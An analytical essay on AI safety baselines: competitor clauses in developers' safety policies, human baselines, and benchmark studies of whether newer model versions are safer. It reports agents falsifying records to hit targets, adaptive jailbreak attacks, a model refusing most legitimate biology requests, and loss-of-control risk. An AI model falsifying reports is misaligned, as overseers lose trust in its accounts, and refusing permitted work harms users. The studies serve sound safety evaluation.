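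### When a weaker competitor makes safeguards pointless

The companies argue that if criminals can already use an unguarded model, guarding an equally capable one takes time and money but protects hardly anybody. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set four conditions for relaxing safeguards: the company would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

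For deliberate misuse, the argument works only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot. Downloading and running an open model takes more skill than typing into a website. Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone, for instance if one plans an attack well and the other writes better code.

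The argument fails for accidents, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't protect a company's own users. Suppose two chatbots have a million users each, and one seriously harms 10 of its users a year while the other, with weaker safeguards, harms 50. If the safer company copies the weaker safeguards, the total rises from 60 people a year to 100. The risk of losing control over AI systems can also add up across models. Williams and colleagues note that if one model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, a second could double that chance, and that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

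A company also has to verify that the conditions hold. It needs to know how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, but companies often keep safeguards secret. Developers struggle to answer such questions even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection, but it applied that protection anyway.

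Outside reviewers face the same uncertainty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating research. If a reviewer with that much access can only call this plausible, a competitor reading a model card will hardly be able to confirm anything rigorously. Companies could do better by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

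OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer only partly limits the damage. If every developer kept such a promise, none could start a decline, because the one with the weakest safeguards would have no weaker competitor to cite as a reason for lowering them. But a single developer that made no such promise could lower its safeguards repeatedly, and all the others could lower theirs to just above its level.

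The marginal argument may also fail in court for a company that relaxes its safeguards. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise all five would escape responsibility for a death they caused together.

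### The European rule for new transport systems

European transport regulation also uses relative risk, but in a way that prevents this decline. The principle GAMAB, named for its French initials, requires a new system to be "globally at least as good" as what exists. According to a description that Williams and colleagues quote, this means the new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

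Under this rule, better technology raises the safety standard for later products. A competitor clause can lower it, because a dangerous product can become a reason to make other products less safe. A regulator would hardly let an airline cut back on maintenance because another airline had more crashes.

The nearest precedent for the AI companies' reasoning is research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a new virus adds a danger that did not exist before. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, while an AI developer that invokes a competitor clause judges the added risk itself.

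According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let developers use openly available models as a baseline when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. They find it less clear whether developers may do the same for safeguards against harmful use.

### What the policies said in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer commits the company to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic explains that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections. It says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

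Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised Anthropic for basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments it considers reasonable. That is a fair description of the change. Comparing each version of the policy only with the previous one would hide how far it has moved since 2023, when only an extreme emergency could justify looser restrictions.

But the new policy makes a marginal argument harder to hide. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to acknowledge in it when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of other companies' models. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other companies, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected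 its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that reports covering both overall and marginal risk let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk too high.

The policy also uses comparisons with competitors to make its own rules stricter. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed those safeguards. If a competitor has such a model but weak safeguards, which is when the marginal argument is most tempting, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

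*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the company with a different baseline, a world in which it does not exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls founding Anthropic in the belief that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be in that world. He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the field. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so whether the company has lowered the risk is a matter of judgement.

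OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025 and is part of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal obligations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company still used it in September to class Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability.

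Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any leading model continues reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It also said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. Such a safety case has to show that the developer's own system is safe enough, and a competitor's weak safeguards are not evidence of that. If OpenAI keeps the competitor clause alongside such a requirement, it will have to decide which takes priority.

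### Neighbouring streams and a lost original

The idea of a reference condition fits these two baselines better than it fits a model's earlier versions. Competitors' models are like the other streams in a region, and the best of them correspond to the least disturbed condition, which can itself decline. A competitor clause is worse than a comparison with the best models, because it makes the pollution of one stream a reason to pollute another.

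Comparing a company with its best competitors would help, but even the best may not be very good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that combined the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%.

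Those figures cover written promises from before the 2026 revisions, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a definition, outsiders have no fixed standard for noticing when a company gradually accepts more risk.

Like the original state of a stream, the world before AI really existed. Choosing a date for it is difficult, as it is for ecologists. A baseline of 2023 technology already includes capable chatbots, much as the landscape just before European settlement already included Indigenous farming. Other things, such as computer security and laboratory equipment, have also changed since 2023, so AI isn't responsible for every difference.

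### People who work without AI

To measure what AI adds, researchers need to know how well people do without it. They can have one group do tasks with a model and another do the same tasks without it, then compare the results. The second group's results serve as a human baseline, which can be unreliable. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure reliably how models compare with people. They published recommendations and a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines.

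A human baseline depends on which humans take part and what tools they have. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, covers models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind. A footnote to the second threshold explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The first threshold has no such note, so the policy is explicit about the baseline for only one of the two.

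A developer can store a 2023 model and give it to a comparison group in 2026, but this recreates only part of the 2023 baseline. The people in the group may have spent three years working with AI, and may have learned from it or lost skills they no longer practise.

An AI-free group can also be AI-free in name only. Suppose that people complete 20% of a set of tasks without AI and 40% with it, a true difference of 20 points. If 30% of the comparison group secretly use AI, that group completes 26%, and the measured difference falls to 14 points. In general, if a share c of the comparison group uses the same AI with the same benefit,

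measured difference = true difference × (1 − c).

This error makes a model look less dangerous than it is, just as patients who switch treatments during a drug trial can make an inferior drug look equivalent. Lost skill makes the model look more dangerous. In this invented example, if people out of practice complete only 15% of the tasks without AI, the measured difference rises to 25 percentage points. The two errors could partly cancel out without the researchers knowing. Recruiting only people willing to work without AI does not easily solve the problem, because they may differ from everyone else in skill or experience.

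Researchers could reduce the problem by collecting human baselines on a wide range of tasks now and keeping the full work as well as the scores, so that later graders can mark the work again.

Anthropic has already found it difficult to define a threshold by comparison with progress without AI. Its policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so if models normally become 9 times better in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would become 81 times better instead.

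No leading developer can run a second copy of itself without AI to see how fast it would progress. The policy therefore also compares progress with the fastest pace over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI's help alone would not be enough to meet the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3 without AI, and AI keeps it at 9. AI has doubled the pace, because growing by a factor of 9 would take two years at the slower rate, but the pace is no faster than before and so does not meet the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend is less likely to lead to runaway acceleration. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

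On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though that assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report is about a single model, while the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

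## Do newer versions turn out less safe?

Newer language models are mostly safer than models from a few years earlier, but a single update is almost as likely to lower a model's safety scores as to raise them. Google's Flash models showed a similar mixture, though only in Google's own figures. Other researchers have run the same tests on older and newer versions and published enough detail to compare the results with more than one baseline.

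### Nine updates to AI agents

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* has 40 scenarios in which an AI agent is under pressure to reach a performance target that conflicts with its rules. In one, the target is to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the patients on file qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or falsify records. Each scenario has two wordings, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only explains what is at stake, so each model gets up to 80 runs. Language models acting as judges score every run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as a violation.

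The researchers compared current models from nine product families with 2025 releases from the same families.

| Family | Older version | Newer version | Change (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 to 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT (5.1 to 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, small (3 to 3.6) | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
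| Kimi K2 (0905 to 2.6) | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus (4.5 to 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM (4.6 to 5.1) | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M (2 to 2.7) | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, large (3 to 3.6) | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro (3.0 to 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Violations fell in five families and rose in four, but only the Grok and GPT intervals exclude zero. The other seven changes could be due to the particular scenarios the researchers wrote. Comparing nine families also creates some risk of a false alarm. Grok's rise is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT's is about 2.7 times, which is borderline after allowing for nine comparisons.

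The grading probably accounts for part of both rises. Three of the four judges were more lenient towards their own runs than the other judges were, so the researchers excluded each judge's scores for itself. This left GPT-5.5 with three judges, while GPT-5.1 apparently had four, including GPT-5.5. Three of GPT-5.5's 17 violations count only because the researchers excluded its own vote. With all four judges, its violation rate would be 17.5%, and GPT's rise would be about 11 points instead of 15. Using all four judges would also reduce Grok's rise to about 19 points. No human checked the scores.

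The results look better when judged by how bad the behaviour was. Average severity fell in seven of the nine families, including Kimi and the smaller Qwen model, whose violation rates rose slightly. GLM's average fell from 1.96 to 0.92, a drop too large for the choice of scenarios to explain.

Comparing the models with their competitors would reverse two of the verdicts. GPT-5.5 had the third-lowest violation rate of the 12 current models tested, even though it did worse than its predecessor. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor, but its rate was about twice GPT-5.5's. If the standard were an absolute limit of 10%, for example, only GPT-5.1 and the two Claude models in the table would pass.

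The older model in each pair is not always the direct predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 between 4.5 and 4.7. The results therefore can't show whether GPT's violations rose in one update or over several.

### How much of the change is chance

Fan and colleagues audited three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, which makes it possible to distinguish single steps from longer changes. Across 180 evaluations, scores fell in 19 of the 40 steps from one generation to the next (47.5%).

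To estimate how much of this was noise, the researchers simulated models whose underlying ability never changed. The simulated scores moved by an average of 2.2 points per step, compared with the 8.0 points observed. Chance alone therefore can't explain the typical change, though it could explain many of the individual declines.

Each score combines about 600 answers. If the answers were independent, chance would move a score by more than about six points in only one step out of 20. Only four of the 19 declines were larger than six points, compared with 15 of the 21 improvements. Although scores fell almost as often as they rose, most of the clear changes were improvements. The calculation is rough because the 600 answers come from only 200 questions, each asked in three wordings. Also, only two of the five benchmarks tested safety in the narrow sense, while the others tested truthfulness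 and bias.

Comparing the newest model with the first generation instead of the previous one changes whether safety appears to have declined in four of the 20 combinations of model line and benchmark. The newest Qwen model scored lower than its predecessor on all five benchmarks but higher than the first generation on two. Across all four lines, scores fell in 35% of comparisons between the first and third generations, which is less often than between consecutive generations.

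*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested the same three Gemma models and their successor with an automated attacker that adapted to each model. The attacker succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The success rate fell by 21.3 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, but more than two-thirds of that drop only reversed the rise between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Gemma 4's rate was 6.7 points lower than Gemma 2's.

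Mitra ran the attacker three times on each model, and every run against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The pattern is consistent, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. When two models are compared, their six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those divisions separate the high results completely from the low ones. A standard test therefore can't give a p-value below 10%, however large the gap.

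Gemma 3's decline did not appear on the two safety benchmarks that Fan and colleagues used, where it scored about the same as Gemma 2. A model can hold steady on a fixed set of questions while getting worse at resisting an attacker that adapts.

A fixed set of prompts would also have exaggerated Gemma 4's progress. When Mitra reused the prompts developed against Gemma 3, only 2.4% succeeded against Gemma 4, a fourteenfold drop from the success rate against Gemma 3. With an attacker adapted to each model, the rate fell less than threefold.

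### A long fall with frequent rises

The best evidence that models become safer over time comes from Nakao and Takemoto's *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). They put 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%.

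The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one and 0 would mean no relation. If the data roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.61 means that the newer of two randomly chosen models is safer about 72% of the time. The correlation was weaker among proprietary models alone (−0.40) and among open-weight models alone (−0.46). Within either group, the newer of two models would be less safe about a third of the time.

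Newer models are often larger too, so Nakao and Takemoto separated the effects of release date and size in 45 open-weight models. Both mattered, and release date mattered slightly more. Claude and GPT models improved consistently over time, while the trend was weaker or uneven for Gemini and Qwen.

The study has weak points. A single model, GPT-5.4, judged the answers, including those of other GPT models, and the researchers checked only 45 answers by hand. They also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, so the results may not apply to models that people normally use with extended reasoning on.

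A long decline in violations is compatible with frequent increases from one version to the next. Let each update lower the violation rate by d points on average, with individual updates scattered around that average by a standard deviation of s. If the updates are independent and the scatter follows a bell curve, then

chance that the model is worse after n updates = Φ(−d√n / s),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. Suppose that d is 2 and s is 8. One update then has a 40% chance of making the model worse. After four updates the chance that it is worse than at the start is 31%, and after 16 it is 16%. The average improvement grows in proportion to the number of updates, but the scatter grows only with its square root.

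A model that happens to do unusually well also makes its successor look bad. GPT-5.1's rate of 6.3% on the agent benchmark was the third-lowest of all 21 models tested, so its successor had much more room to get worse than to improve. At the other extreme, GPT-3.5 Turbo committed violations in 93.3% of cases in the hospital study, so every later GPT model tested would pass a comparison with it.

The tests also measure different behaviour: the hospital study tests whether models refuse harmful orders, and the agent benchmark tests whether they stay honest when they can't reach a target. GPT models could therefore have improved steadily in the hospital study even though GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.1 on the agent benchmark.

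Other evaluations also found uneven progress. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which ranked 18 models, describes a "non-linear trajectory" across versions of the same family. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a test of agents, reports that newer versions were safer in some families but that the size of the improvement varied.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) seems to disagree. It found that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family than between families, and concluded that one version represents its family reasonably well. Both findings can be true, since a ten-point change within a family may be small compared with the differences between families. Testing one version may therefore be enough to tell a cautious family from a permissive one, but not to decide whether to install an update.

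### When a version changes how often it refuses

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared two generations of four model families that accept images as well as text. They gave both generations the same 726 prompts, written by 26 professional testers, and collected 82,256 human ratings of the answers.

| Family | Older model | Newer model | Successful attacks, older | Successful attacks, newer |
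|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral | 12B | Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen | VL Plus | Omni | 39% | 34% |

The newer versions of GPT and Claude were less safe than their predecessors, while those of Pixtral and Qwen were safer. Even so, Claude was still the safest of the four newer models and Pixtral the least safe. GPT got worse overall because it did worse on prompts with images, although it improved on text alone.

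The newer GPT and Claude models refused far fewer prompts than the older ones, and a refusal counts as harmless. The rate of successful attacks is the product of two things:

successful attacks = share of prompts answered × share of those answers that are harmful.

Claude's rise from 9% to 19% could therefore have happened even if its answers became safer. For example, using shares invented to fit the published totals, an old model that answered 20% of the prompts, with 45% of those answers harmful, would score 9%. A new model that answered 50%, with 38% of those answers harmful, would score 19%. The prompts were all meant to cause harm, so the extra harmful answers are a real regression on this test. But a developer would respond differently to a model that answers too often than to one whose answers have become more dangerous.

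A newer version can also become more restrictive. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent the same 141 biology prompts to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each. The first two versions behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of legitimate research requests, up from 32.9%, but detected no more of the harmful ones because detection was already at 100%. A test that counted only violations would have missed the change. On the agent benchmark, Opus 4.7 looks like a small improvement over 4.5.

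Nakao and Takemoto checked for this by rewriting each of their harmful instructions as a harmless one. Across all 72 models, the safer ones did not refuse harmless instructions noticeably more often. But within the Claude and Gemini families, versions with fewer violations refused more of them, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.82. Each correlation is based on only seven models, but they suggest that some of the differences between versions in these families come from changes in general caution.

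### When the graders differ

Ford's team used 17 raters for the older models and a separate group of 12 for the newer ones, so the newer models could look worse if the second group was stricter. Stricter raters would tend to push all four families' results in the same direction, so they can't easily explain why GPT and Claude got worse while Pixtral and Qwen got better. But a stricter second group could still mean that GPT and Claude worsened less than the results suggest and that Pixtral and Qwen improved more.

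The rates above come from the paper's appendix, but its main text gives lower rates for the older GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.5. If the main text is right, GPT and Claude got worse by more than the table shows.

The Gemma results depend heavily on the scoring rule. Mitra originally counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. A revision in November 2026 counted only answers that a judge also considered harmful, which reduced Gemma 3's rate from 68.7% to 33.7% and Gemma 4's from 33.9% to 12.3%. The order of the four models stayed the same, but comparing Gemma 3's rate under the new rule with Gemma 4's under the old one would show no improvement. The new rule is also uncertain, since a larger judge confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the original judge had labelled harmful.

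*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) seems to have made this kind of mistake. It reports that average safety scores rose from 5.50 in an earlier evaluation of Llama 3.1 models to between 9.70 and 10.36 for current Llama models, and attributes the increase to safety training. But one of the "current" models was Llama-3.1-8B, from the same July 2024 release as the models in the earlier evaluation, so later training can't explain its higher score. Most of the gain probably comes from differences between the two evaluations.

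### Leaving out the middle version

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested whether programs written by AI models are secure. They covered 32 models from seven families, including three successive versions of each family's main model. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, and automatic tests checked whether the programs worked and whether they withstood an attack.

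The main measure is the gap between the share of tasks a model solves and the share it solves securely. When a model gets 50 attempts at each task, the gap is the share of tasks for which it produces a working program but never a secure one. The table shows the change in this gap in percentage points. A positive number means the gap widened, which is worse. The researchers tested the first two comparisons for significance, and the last column is the difference between those two.

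| Family | Middle version compared with first | Newest compared with first | Newest compared with middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −11.4 | −10.7 | +0.7 |
| OpenAI | −18.1 | −14.8 | +3.3 |
| Qwen | +7.4 | −3.3 | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek | −11.4 | −16.0 | −4.6 |
| Z.ai | +4.2 | −7.7 | −11.9 |
| Moonshot | +3.6 | No clear change | Narrower |
| MiniMax | −0.2 | −8.5 | −8.3 |

For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened significantly at the middle version and then narrowed. Someone who tested only the first and newest versions would miss this, but a programmer who had upgraded to the middle version would have received less secure code. The newest models from OpenAI and Google, by contrast, look much better than the first versions but slightly worse than the versions just before them. These last differences are small, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

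The widening in the three families is somewhat uncertain. It appeared with 50 attempts but not with a single attempt, which is closer to how most programmers use a model. The researchers made 28 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce one or two significant results, and the evidence for Z.ai and Moonshot is only moderately strong. Qwen's result is stronger, but it could have arisen because its middle version was a specialised coding model that, unlike the versions before and after it, did not reason before answering.

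Whether newer versions look less safe also depends on the measure. With a single attempt, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure hardly changed from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, falling from about 31 to 28 points. But the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%, so the insecure share of working programs fell from about 44% to about 30%. In all seven families, the newest main model produced secure, working code more often than the first.

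The test is older than most of the models, so prior exposure to its tasks could exaggerate the long-term improvement but would not explain a decline. For the first Google and OpenAI versions, Santos de Moura and colleagues reused results from the team that built the test, because Google no longer offers Gemini 1.5.

Even three versions per family can miss a regression. OpenAI's were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves out GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.
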